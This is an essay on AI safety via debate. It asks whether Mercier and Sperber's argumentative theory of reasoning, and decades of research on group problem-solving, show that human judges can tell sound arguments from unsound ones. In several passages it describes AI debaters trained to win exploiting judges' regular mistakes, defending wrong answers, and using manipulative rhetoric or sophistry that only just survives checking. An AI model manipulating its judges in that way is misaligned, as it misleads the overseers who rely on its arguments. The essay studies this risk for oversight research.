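# The argumentative theory of reasoning as a reason to trust human judges in AI debate

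## What a debate judge must do, and what the theory says people can do

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer themselves. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a person, decides which answer is right. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue, in their argumentative theory of reasoning, that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments to convince others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. Some AI safety researchers have taken this theory as a reason to think that people can judge debates well. Whether it is a good reason depends on what people do well when they listen to an argument, and on what kind of question the argument is about.

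Developers need such a method because much of AI training relies on people rating a system's outputs, which works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are other tasks a person cannot do but can recognize when done well, such as a robot's backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to find unaided. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might any criticism of that criticism. A debate follows this chain of objections until it reaches something a person can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe the aim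 as breaking the problem down into "a manageable subtask".

Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters pick the one line of argument that they think will decide the question, and the judge follows only that line, without anyone listing everything relevant to choosing a vacation.

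The judge sees the question, the two answers and the debaters' statements, and then names a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss. The verdict also serves as the training signal, so the debaters, which can be two copies of the same model, learn to do more of whatever wins. A judge's mistake can therefore affect more than one verdict, because the debaters can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make regularly. After training, a user can ask for the answer and skip the debate.

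AI debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can watch two strong programs play the game out and count the score at the end. But a debate judge must reason to a verdict instead of mechanically counting a score, and people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves and left it to experiments to settle whether people judge well enough.

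Mercier and Sperber's theory looks useful here. *The Argumentative Theory*, a 2016 review article by Mercier, describes people as "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments and "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's, a contrast known as the production-evaluation asymmetry. People are biased in that they mainly find arguments that support their own view, which is called myside bias. They are lazy in that they offer the first passable argument and wait for the other side's response. Mercier's example is a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between an apartment in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin says that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. He could have prepared for the reply that it would lengthen Sarah's, but she might have raised any of a dozen other objections, and it takes less effort to find out which one she has. As the listener, Sarah does not want a poor argument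 to sway her, but she would lose out if she ignored a good one. Mercier and Sperber trace both halves of the asymmetry to evolution.

Debate seems well suited to the abilities the theory attributes to people. The debaters produce the arguments, and the human only has to evaluate them, which the theory says people do well. The debaters' one-sidedness does no obvious harm, since each side has its own advocate. Mercier also holds that evaluation works best when people disagree, and a debate guarantees disagreement.

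A debate judge's task does not perfectly match what the theory says people can do. Mercier distinguishes taking part in a discussion from merely receiving an argument. People who receive an argument and cannot reply often think of counterarguments that nobody addresses, and some end up more convinced of their original view. The judge in the basic form of debate is in roughly this position, reading or listening without a turn to speak. The opposing debater may or may not raise the objection the judge has in mind.

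### Four claims

The hopeful reading of the theory runs together four claims, any of which could be true without the next:

(1) People are stricter with others' arguments than with their own.

(2) People accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones well enough to rely on.

(3) In discussion, the correct answer spreads.

(4) All this still holds when the arguers know far more than the judge and have trained to win.

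Claim (1) is about strictness, meaning how readily a person rejects arguments of any kind. Claim (2) is about discrimination, meaning how well the person separates sound arguments from unsound ones. A reader might accept eight in ten of her own arguments and four in ten of other people's, regardless of whether the arguments are sound. Claim (1) is true of her, but she would be useless as a judge because she is as likely to accept an unsound argument from someone else as a sound one. Mercier's phrase "objective and demanding" covers both qualities, so the theory includes both claims. But an experiment showing only that people are demanding does not establish that they are objective.

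The difference matters in a debate because "exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as such", as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their experiment, 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong.

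The step from (3) to (4) fails for other reasons. In an ordinary discussion group, the members know about as much as one another, and those who are wrong usually believe what they are saying. They also benefit if the group gets the answer right. Mercier treats this last condition as essential. Unless the participants "share some incentives", which may be no more than a common wish for accurate beliefs, they have no reason to argue constructively. In a more recent encyclopedia entry (Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*), he again says that discussion helps when a group has common incentives and disagrees about something. AI debaters disagree but lack the common incentives. A group member who sees the mistake can say so and change sides, but a debater with the wrong answer gains nothing by conceding while it can still win. Training has also favoured arguments that persuade judges,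 so the debater no longer just offers whatever comes to mind first.

Irving and colleagues answer that the liar's opponent is just as strong and well informed, and wins by exposing the lie, so rivalry could keep debaters honest as goodwill does in a group. This argument deserves some weight, and rivalry may have that effect. But it is a different mechanism from goodwill, so the success of cooperative groups is not evidence that it works.

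### Two puzzles

Many of the experiments on groups and on argument evaluation use one of two puzzles, and it is hard to tell how much the results show without working through both.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 4 and 7. The rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

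Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. *Psychology Classics* (2012) gives figures from a 1971 study by Wason and Diana Shapiro, in which about 45% chose A and 4, about 35% chose only A, and around 4% chose the correct answer, A and 7. People can find the correct answer by asking, for each card, whether anything on its hidden side could break the rule.

| Visible side | Hidden side that would break the rule | Turn it over? |
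|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number | Yes |
| D | None, since the rule covers only cards with a vowel | No |
| 4 | None: a vowel fits the rule, and a consonant falls outside it | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

According to an article in Nautilus, the common mistake comes from "matching bias", a tendency to pick the items that the rule mentions. The rule mentions vowels and even numbers, so people pick the A and the 4.

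To convince someone who chose A and 4, one might begin with the 7. If it has an A on the back, it pairs a vowel with an odd number and the rule is false, so not turning it over risks a wrong verdict. The 4 can't show that the rule is false. If there is a vowel behind it, the card fits the rule, and if there is a consonant, the rule doesn't apply. If the listener objects that a vowel would at least support the rule, one can reply that it would be one more card that fits, but the rule could still fail at the 7. If this doesn't work, one can change the subject matter and keep the logic. The rule is now that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but not the 25-year-old, who may drink anything. The 25-year-old corresponds to the 4, and the 16-year-old to the 7.

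The bat-and-ball problem is shorter. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made it part of a three-question test of whether people stop to examine their first thought. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball does. What is the price of the ball? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, and it is wrong. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and so

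*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. People who get this wrong have little sense that they've made a mistake. In Frederick's data, those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

A short explanation without algebra can convince people of the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, gave people an explanation a few lines long. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which contradicts the problem. If the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is right. Of 104 people who did not already know the solution, 21.2% solved the original problem before reading the explanation, and 68.3% solved a similar one about a banana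 and an apple afterwards. The second problem was a harder test than asking people whether they accepted the explanation, because they had to apply it to new numbers, and nearly a third failed.

Both puzzles have a solution that is hard to find but, in Frederick's words, "easily understood when explained". People have to get past a tempting wrong answer to find it, but they can check it with one addition or by briefly imagining the back of a card.

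People do not always check an answer, even when checking is easy. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) summarises a long series of experiments by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick. Telling people that the answer was not 10 cents raised the share of correct answers by only 16 to 23 percentage points. When the question asked people to consider whether the answer might be 5 cents, which is correct, 31% got it right. When it gave them that answer and told them to enter it, 77% did. An economist discussing this work in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) would have liked to see a version with money at stake, in case some respondents were joking, but doubts that joking explains the results. None of these prompts gave people a reason, whereas the explanation that Boissin and colleagues used did. The studies used different people, so the percentages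 are not directly comparable, but Mercier would expect this pattern, in which an argument persuades people whom a bare assertion does not.

### Recognising a correct argument

A debate judge must recognise the correct argument as well as reach the right answer. This means accepting a sound argument, and rejecting the best unsound argument for the opposite answer, on the basis of their content. Someone who enters the right answer, 5, because the instructions gave it has not recognised a correct argument, and neither has a judge who sides with the more confident debater and happens to be right.

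Someone who follows the explanation from Boissin and colleagues has met half of the definition. The other half requires somebody to make the best possible case for 10 cents, and there is hardly a case to make. The best argument is that $1.10 splits neatly into $1.00 and 10 cents, which a single subtraction refutes. The popular answer to the selection task has a slightly better defence, the one about the vowel behind the 4, but it also fails once the listener thinks about the 7. People who do well on these puzzles have therefore shown that they can tell a sound argument from a weak one.

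Irving and colleagues describe a much harder case, in which the judge must decide whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know what most of the words mean, so at this point the sound and unsound arguments look much the same, and the judge has no direct way to check which is right. The debaters would have to keep narrowing the dispute to a single inference simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether people are any good at checking logical statements that contain words they do not understand.

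## Research on problem-solving groups, 1932 to 1998

The idea that a correct answer spreads through a group is much older than the argumentative theory. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave students three puzzles about moving people or objects under restrictive rules. In the first, three husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no husband will let his wife be with another man unless he is there too. The second is a similar crossing with missionaries and cannibals. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

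Shaw had 21 students from a social psychology class work alone and the other 20 work in five groups of four. The groups solved the problem in 8 of their 15 attempts, and the individuals in 5 of their 63. Shaw attributed the difference to group members catching each other's errors.

Her result is weaker than it looks. The same five groups tried all three puzzles, so the 15 attempts were not independent. Two groups solved everything, two solved nothing, and the fifth solved two. There is also a duller explanation for the groups' success, which Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out. A group of four has four chances of including someone who would have solved the puzzle anyway. If an individual succeeds with probability $P_I$, all *k* members of a group fail with probability $(1-P_I)^k$, and the chance that at least one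 succeeds is

$$P_G = 1-(1-P_I)^k.$$

Any benefit from discussion has to show up as success beyond this baseline.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Baseline for groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 14% | 60% | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 9.5% | 40% | 33% |

Chance could easily explain the gap between the groups and the baseline on the first and third puzzles. It could less easily explain the gap on the second, which three of the five groups solved but no individual did. Lorge and Solomon put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 3%.

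They called this a model without interaction, but it assumes that when one member solves the problem, the other three go along with the solution. Lorge and Solomon did not expect to see "an unable majority preventing an able minority from solving the problem", and they chose a statistical test that ignored the possibility. This seems fair for Shaw's puzzles, because anyone can check a proposed crossing move by move for a wife left with the wrong man. But the assumption matters a good deal for AI debate, where the judge is often in the position of the unable majority.

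Lorge and Solomon's second model explains how a group can solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone. Thirteen of Shaw's 21 individuals got the first move of the jealous-husbands puzzle wrong, whereas no group did. Suppose the puzzle has two stages, and that 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group then succeeds if it has at least one person who can do both stages, or at least one for each. For groups of four this gives a success rate of 61%, close to the 60% that Shaw's groups achieved. Lorge and Solomon picked the percentages to produce this match, so it shows only that pooling partial solutions could be enough to explain Shaw's result.

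### From members' answers to the group's answer

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis generalised this kind of calculation. His framework of social decision schemes, which Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) explain in *Bias in Judgment*, links the answers that members hold before a discussion to the answer the group gives after it. Suppose each member of a group of *r* people is right with probability *p*. The probability that the group starts out with exactly *i* correct members is

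$$\pi_i = \binom{r}{i}p^i(1-p)^{r-i}.$$

A decision scheme specifies, for each starting point *i*, the probability $d_i$ that the group reaches the right answer. The predicted share of correct groups is the sum of $\pi_i d_i$ over all *i*. The same approach works for more than two possible answers, with a matrix in place of the $d_i$.

Three schemes matter most here. Under **truth wins**, one correct member is enough:

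$$P_{TW} = 1-(1-p)^r.$$

This is Lorge and Solomon's baseline again, now read as a description of how groups behave. Under **truth-supported wins**, the correct member needs an ally, so groups with exactly one correct member fail as well:

$$P_{TSW} = 1-(1-p)^r-rp(1-p)^{r-1}.$$

Under **majority wins**, the group is right only if more than half its members were right to begin with:

$$P_{MW} = \sum_{i>r/2}\binom{r}{i}p^i(1-p)^{r-i}.$$

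Take a puzzle that 10% of people solve alone, and put them in groups of five.

| Correct members at the start | Share of groups | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 32.8% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 7.3% | right | right | wrong |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | right | right | right |
| **Predicted share of correct groups** | | **41%** | **8%** | **1%** |

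So discussion makes people four times as likely to be right under the first scheme, and about a tenth as likely under the third. Some researchers define a majority as two-thirds, or four people in a group of five, which lowers the prediction to about 0.05%.

The schemes' predictions differ this much only when few people know the answer. If 70% of individuals are right, the three predictions are 99.8%, 97% and 84%, and distinguishing the first two requires many groups. Hard puzzles with a definite answer, like the selection task, are therefore much better tests of the truth-wins scheme than easy ones.

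A scheme describes only how a discussion starts and ends. As Kerr and colleagues point out, the numbers $d_i$ summarize everything in between, which may include persuasion, conformity and deference. If groups follow truth wins and one member is correct, the others usually adopt that member's answer, but this could be because of the member's argument or how confidently they put it. Later experiments tried to separate these two explanations.

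### Which scheme fits which task

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who worked on group problem solving for decades, used Davis's schemes to compare tasks, which he placed on a continuum. At one end are intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, which have an answer that can be shown to be correct within a shared system like logic or arithmetic. At the other end are judgmental tasks, which call for an evaluation or estimate that nobody in the group can demonstrate to be right. Choosing the best painting in a show is judgmental because the committee must first decide what counts as good, and reasonable committees will decide differently.

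The main finding was that groups need fewer correct members when the answer is easier to demonstrate. On mathematical problems, the best-fitting model was "truth wins", in which one correct member is enough. On vocabulary questions and verbal analogies, a correct member usually needed support from a second. Someone who knows what a rare word means can't prove it without a dictionary, but a second person independently remembering the same meaning is decent evidence. On judgmental tasks, groups tended to go with the majority. *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011), which concentrates on tasks with demonstrably correct solutions, concludes that cooperative groups outperform individuals on a wide range of problems.

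The restriction to such tasks is important. Kerr and colleagues reviewed studies of 15 biases in judgment and found that discussion sometimes reduced a bias, sometimes left it unchanged and, slightly more often than either, made it worse.

### The selection task in groups

Proponents of the argumentative theory most often cite a result that David Moshman and Molly Geil published in 1998. They gave 143 undergraduates the abstract version of Wason's selection task, the puzzle with four cards and a rule about vowels and even numbers. Thirty-two worked alone, and the others formed 20 groups of five or six. Half the groups discussed the puzzle immediately, and in the other half each member first chose cards alone.

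Of the students who worked alone, 9% turned over the right cards. Of the groups, 75% did.

*Why do humans reason?*, the 2011 article that made Mercier and Sperber's theory widely known, gives the figures as about 10% for individuals and 80% for groups. The 10% is a fair summary of many studies. The 80% is correct for only one of Moshman and Geil's two group conditions, in which members thought about the problem alone before discussing it. Groups that went straight into discussion got 70%, the figure that *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) quotes. With only ten groups in each condition, the two results differ by a single group, so the combined figure of 75% is the better one to remember.

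The transcripts suggest that the students did more than copy whoever seemed cleverest. According to Mercier and Sperber, most participants changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Mercier and Sperber add that cleverness would be a poor guide anyway, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on this task. Extra effort in company also seems unlikely to explain the groups' success, because paying people to do well on the selection task doesn't help much. However, Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few studies of group problem-solving have observed the discussions directly, so it remains unclear how often the members who are right demonstrate the solution to the others.

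### Better than truth wins

Moshman and Geil's groups did better than truth wins predicts. If 9% of individuals are right, the predicted success rate is 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. About eight of the 20 groups should have contained someone who could solve the task alone, but 15 groups solved it. On these figures, roughly half of the successful groups started with no member who knew the answer.

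This inference rests on a small sample, since the 9% stands for three people out of 32. If the true rate among these students had been 20%, truth wins would predict a group success rate between 67% and 74%, leaving almost nothing to explain. At that rate, a sample of 32 would contain three or fewer solvers about 9% of the time, so a true rate of 20% is conceivable. But most other studies of individuals have also found rates near 10%, which makes it less likely.

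Lorge and Solomon's stages offer a plausible account of how a group could find an answer that none of its members had. For example, one student might choose A and 4, and another A, 4 and 7, which are both wrong. The second can explain that the 7 matters because a vowel behind it would break the rule. The first, or someone else who had picked only the A, may then notice that nothing behind the 4 could break it. The group combines their correct ideas and drops the incorrect ones. Mercier and Sperber describe this process and use the term "assembly bonus effect" for a group outperforming its best member. They cite about ten studies that found the effect, although Kerr and colleagues had called it "elusive" in 1996.

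Pooling makes the group's achievement more impressive, but members still have to recognise what is correct. If anything, pooling makes this more necessary, since they have to sort the good pieces from the bad several times.

Later studies have confirmed that groups do much better than individuals on the selection task, usually by a smaller margin. Massolo and colleagues list two. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu found in 2007 that 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were right. In a 2016 study by Mercier and others, the figures were 20% and 63%. The 2007 result exceeds the truth-wins prediction for any group of up to seven people. The 2016 result doesn't clearly exceed it, since the prediction is 59% for groups of four and 67% for groups of five. The correct answer seems to spread reliably once someone has it, while the extra gain from pooling appears in only some studies.

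Maciejovsky and Budescu also found that people did better when they competed, which suggests that people don't need to cooperate fully to do well. This has some relevance to AI debate because debaters compete too. However, competing to find the right answer is different from having to defend the wrong one, as a debater may have to do.

Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos assembled the largest body of evidence, *DeliData* (2021), a public collection of 500 discussions of the selection task in groups of two to five. Participants chose cards alone, discussed the task by text chat and then chose again. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports 1,974 participants, compared with Moshman and Geil's 143. Performance improved after discussion in 64% of the groups. This figure is not comparable to Moshman and Geil's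 75% success rate, because a group can improve without getting the whole answer right.

In *DeliData*, 43.8% of the groups that finished with the correct answer had no member who had found it alone. This evidence is direct: each participant's answer was recorded before the discussion, so nobody has to estimate how many solvers the groups contained. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the result, because four cards allow 16 different selections. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), which uses the same data, also treats the improvement as a sign that discussion does more than pass on the best member's answer.

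In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to guess how well individuals and groups do on the selection task. Every sample underestimated the benefit of discussion, even after an explanation of the correct answer. A person's intuition that a judge couldn't learn much from listening to an argument is therefore weak evidence, since such intuitions are too pessimistic on at least this task.

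### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that a problem has to meet for its solution to be demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system, verbal or mathematical, in which to solve the problem.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who don't have the correct answer know enough about the system to recognise that answer as correct if someone proposes it.
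4. The members who do have it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

The bat-and-ball problem meets all four conditions in a group of ordinary adults. Everyone accepts arithmetic, the two amounts in the question determine the answer, anyone can add $0.05 to $1.05, and the explanation takes seconds. If the question leaves out the fact that the bat costs a dollar more, the second condition fails and no answer can be demonstrated. If the person with the right answer would rather keep quiet, the fourth condition fails. In an interview with Niccum (2022), the management researcher Nate Meikle gives the example of an employee who cares more about keeping the boss happy than about the group being right.

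The third condition concerns the people who are wrong. If someone explains the bat-and-ball problem to a child who cannot yet add, the answer is still 5 cents and the proof is still valid, but the child can only take that person's word for it. Demonstrability therefore depends on the audience as well as the problem. A theorem may be demonstrable to specialists but not to the person who has to decide whether to rely on it.

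A debate judge who doesn't know the answer is in the same position as the mistaken group members in this list. The people who set up a debate can help meet the other conditions by picking questions that have an answer within an agreed system, giving the debaters the information they need, and relying on training for their ability and motivation. It is harder to ensure that the judge will recognise the correct answer. The judge must also reject the best case for the wrong answer, which members of a cooperative group seldom have to face.

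Researchers established truth wins using problems that meet the third condition. Shaw's students could check a crossing move by move, and Moshman and Geil's could imagine the back of a card. This makes the finding nearly circular, since a problem counts as demonstrable partly because people who are wrong can recognise the right answer, and truth wins when they do. Avoiding the circularity requires measuring recognition separately, for example by giving people an explanation and then a fresh problem, as Boissin and colleagues did.

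Syllogisms show what can happen when a problem has a definite logical answer but may not meet the third condition. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, working alone or in groups of three to five, whether conclusions followed from their premises. The premises of one item were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses. The proposed conclusion was that some writers are not famous women, which is obviously true but doesn't follow. If every writer were a famous woman and some other famous women were actresses, both premises would hold but the conclusion would be false.

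Groups got 81% of the valid syllogisms right, compared with 68% for individuals. On invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, groups did worse, getting about 50% right compared with 61% for individuals. These items have logical answers as definite as the others, but to convince the group, a member who sees the mistake has to come up with an imaginary world like the one above, and the others have to accept that a world so unlike their own is relevant. This is belief bias, the weakness that Irving and colleagues worried about in debate judges, and it occurred here even though everyone in the discussion wanted the right answer.

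In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi checked which decision scheme best fitted 192 group decisions about such syllogisms. Truth wins came first, matching 78.6% of the decisions, but truth-supported wins matched 77.1%, a difference of only three decisions. The two schemes make the same prediction for groups that start with several correct members, as most of these did. They differ for groups with exactly one correct member. Under truth wins, all of those groups should have succeeded, but only 27% did, and three-quarters of the failures involved an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion.

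That is a poor result for "truth wins" on a task from formal logic, but guessing could explain it without stubborn majorities. The students had only two options, valid and invalid, so some of the lone correct members had probably guessed. Those members could not demonstrate why their answer was right, so the others had no reason to change their minds. On the selection task, which has 16 possible answers, someone who is right has usually understood why.

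*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four separate individuals at working out a hidden rule from examples. If a proposed rule contradicts an example, anyone can show that it is wrong by pointing to that example. A rule that fits all the examples may still be wrong, because other rules fit them too. In the first experiment, the groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at avoiding rules that the examples contradicted, but only as well as the second-best at finding the correct rule. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which relies on refutation, as long as the refutation rests on an example that the judge can see.

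## The argumentative theory, 2000 to 2011

Research on groups showed that people who fail at a puzzle alone can often solve it together, but it did not explain why human reasoning works that way. The argumentative theory offers an evolutionary explanation that starts from the problem of lying. In 2000 Sperber proposed that people have a capacity for reasoning that looks general but evolved specifically to deal with what others tell them. He set out the argument in more detail in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001).

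Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average, because otherwise speakers would stop speaking or listeners would stop listening. Their interests have to overlap, but they don't have to coincide. A listener gains from information that is true and relevant. A speaker gains when the listener believes something that makes the listener act as the speaker wants, whether or not it is true. Sperber summarises a single exchange like this:

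| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is truthful** | Both gain | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| **Speaker is untruthful** | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

The speaker's payoff is the same in both rows, since it depends only on whether the listener trusts. This leaves no stable solution. Speakers could freely deceive listeners who always trusted, while listeners who never trusted would learn nothing from others.

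Sperber thinks repeated dealings solve only part of the problem. Liars can lose their audience, but people go on listening to friends and politicians who have lied to them, and this is often sensible. Someone who lied about one thing may have no reason to lie about the next, and may know things that nobody else does. Listeners do best if they adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation.

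### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title term for the mental mechanisms that protect people against misinformation. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them, but only because everyone is keeping half an eye on everyone else. Listeners can be vigilant towards the source, by considering whether the speaker is competent and honest, and towards the content, by checking whether a message fits what they already believe.

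If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, you have to either trust Lucy less or become less sure that Gil is a doctor, because medical training takes many years. This check takes little effort because understanding Lucy's remark has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind. Nobody could compare every new claim with everything they believe, and Sperber and colleagues call this more limited check "imperfect but cost-effective".

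How well this kind of check works depends on the beliefs of the person making it. Someone who didn't know how long medical training takes would see nothing odd about a 22-year-old doctor. A debate judge may well be in this position, since debate is meant to settle questions that go beyond what the judge knows.

Honest speakers sometimes have a true message that a vigilant listener won't accept on trust, but they can offer an argument for it. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can accept that, and once he does, it seems more likely that Steve has a girlfriend. Sperber gives an extreme case, in which a known liar convinces an audience of a mathematical truth by presenting a clear proof.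 The theory is attractive for AI debate because a judge who can check the arguments doesn't have to trust either debater.

Sperber describes the evolution of arguing as an arms race. Listeners began to check messages for coherence as a defence against deception. Speakers responded by displaying the coherence of their messages, using words such as "if", "therefore" and "but". Listeners then became better at examining these displays, and speakers became better at constructing them. On this account, natural selection favoured the ability both to produce arguments and to evaluate them.

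In the 2001 paper, Sperber is more pessimistic than the theory's later reputation suggests. Checking takes effort and conversation moves fast, so listeners never check everything. A persuader only needs an argument that will survive the checking the audience is likely to do. Sperber concludes that sophistry is part of what makes arguing worthwhile for speakers, and that many beliefs people acquire from others are probably false even when communication is working normally. Rewarding AI debaters for winning could likewise produce arguments that are only good enough to survive the judge's checking.

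*The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) disputes the claim that vigilance is what keeps communication reliable. It uses research on lie detection and animal signalling to defend a view closer to that of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. On this view, communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. If so, people's success in everyday conversation is little evidence of how well they would cope with a debater that has to defend a wrong answer.

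### Why evaluation rests on intuition

People draw most of their inferences without being aware of it. Someone who believes that Joan is in the garden and then hears her in the living room simply changes their mind. Mercier and Sperber reserve the word "reasoning" for considering the reasons for a conclusion. But they hold that judging a reason also comes down to an intuition that the conclusion follows from the premises. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people find the argument convincing as soon as they consider it, but philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good one.

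A person who demanded a further argument for every step would never finish, so it seems people must accept some steps without one. They can still follow long arguments by linking steps that each seem right. In the explanation of the bat-and-ball problem, for example, the listener just sees that $1.10 and 10 cents make $1.20.

Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, suggests where these intuitions come from. The intuition that stops people from drinking bad-smelling milk, without reflection, also lets them evaluate the argument "You shouldn't drink this milk because it smells bad." An appeal to an expert draws on intuitions about whom to trust, and an appeal to popular opinion draws on a feeling that it matters how many people hold a view. Mercier calls these links speculative, but they seem plausible.

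If a judge has no intuition about whether a conclusion follows, as in Irving and colleagues' example of the long proof, the debaters would have to split the step into smaller ones that the judge does have intuitions about. If they can't, the judge can only rely on other intuitions, such as which debater sounds more competent. This is a poor guide when the debaters are two copies of the same model. A judge may also have a strong intuition that is wrong, as people do when they accept an invalid syllogism because its conclusion is true. The honest debater then has to overcome that intuition as well as the opponent's arguments.

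### What the theory predicts

For Mercier and Sperber, the function of a trait is the effect that explains why it evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, but its design may fit one best. People can both run and walk, but the human foot is better suited to walking, which is strong evidence that walking is its main function. In the same way, they look for signs of an argumentative function in how people reason today. They make five main predictions:

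1. People should be good at producing and evaluating arguments.
2. They should reason best in argumentative settings, especially group discussions.
3. They should show a strong confirmation bias when they produce arguments.
4. When they think alone about an opinion they hold, they should mostly find support for it, as if preparing to defend it.
5. When they reason about a decision, they should drift towards options that are easy to justify, even if another option is better.

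Mercier and Sperber say they would consider the theory falsified if these signs were missing, and even more so if the main features of reasoning fitted some other function. Only the first two predictions matter for debate judges. The first is that people are skilled at arguing, which they acknowledge is compatible with other accounts of what reasoning is for. They still had to defend the prediction because the theory would be a "nonstarter" if people were bad at arguing.

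Plenty of research suggested that people were bad at reasoning. On average, about 40% fail to draw a simple inference known as modus tollens. For example, they are told that if a card has a vowel on it, it also has an even number, and that this card has no even number, but they don't conclude that it has no vowel. Mercier and Sperber reply that nobody in such a task is trying to convince the participants of anything. They cite work in which people easily understood the same form of inference when they needed it to evaluate what someone had told them.

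### The evidence on evaluation in 2011

The best-known evidence that people evaluate arguments well comes from a 1979 experiment by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. They gave students arguments for a new comprehensive exam in the final year of university. Some heard strong arguments, such as the claim that graduates of schools with such exams had higher average starting salaries. Others heard weak ones, such as the claim that lacking the exam violated a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks. Among students whom the exam would affect directly, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones.

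This is evidence that listeners were discerning as well as strict, because the same kind of listener responded differently to good and bad arguments. But all the arguments supported the same conclusion, so nobody had to choose between a sound argument for one answer and a clever but unsound argument for its opposite.

In one of the commentaries published with the 2011 article, James Uleman and two co-authors called the inference from this experiment "completely circular". The experimenters had pretested the arguments to confirm which were strong and which were weak, so it was no surprise when the strong ones worked better. Mercier and Sperber answered, correctly, that the difference is real, since salary statistics do support the exam better than a tradition from ancient Greece. But pretesting tends to select pairs of arguments whose difference in quality is easy to see, so the experiment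 can't show how well people judge arguments when the difference is hard to see.

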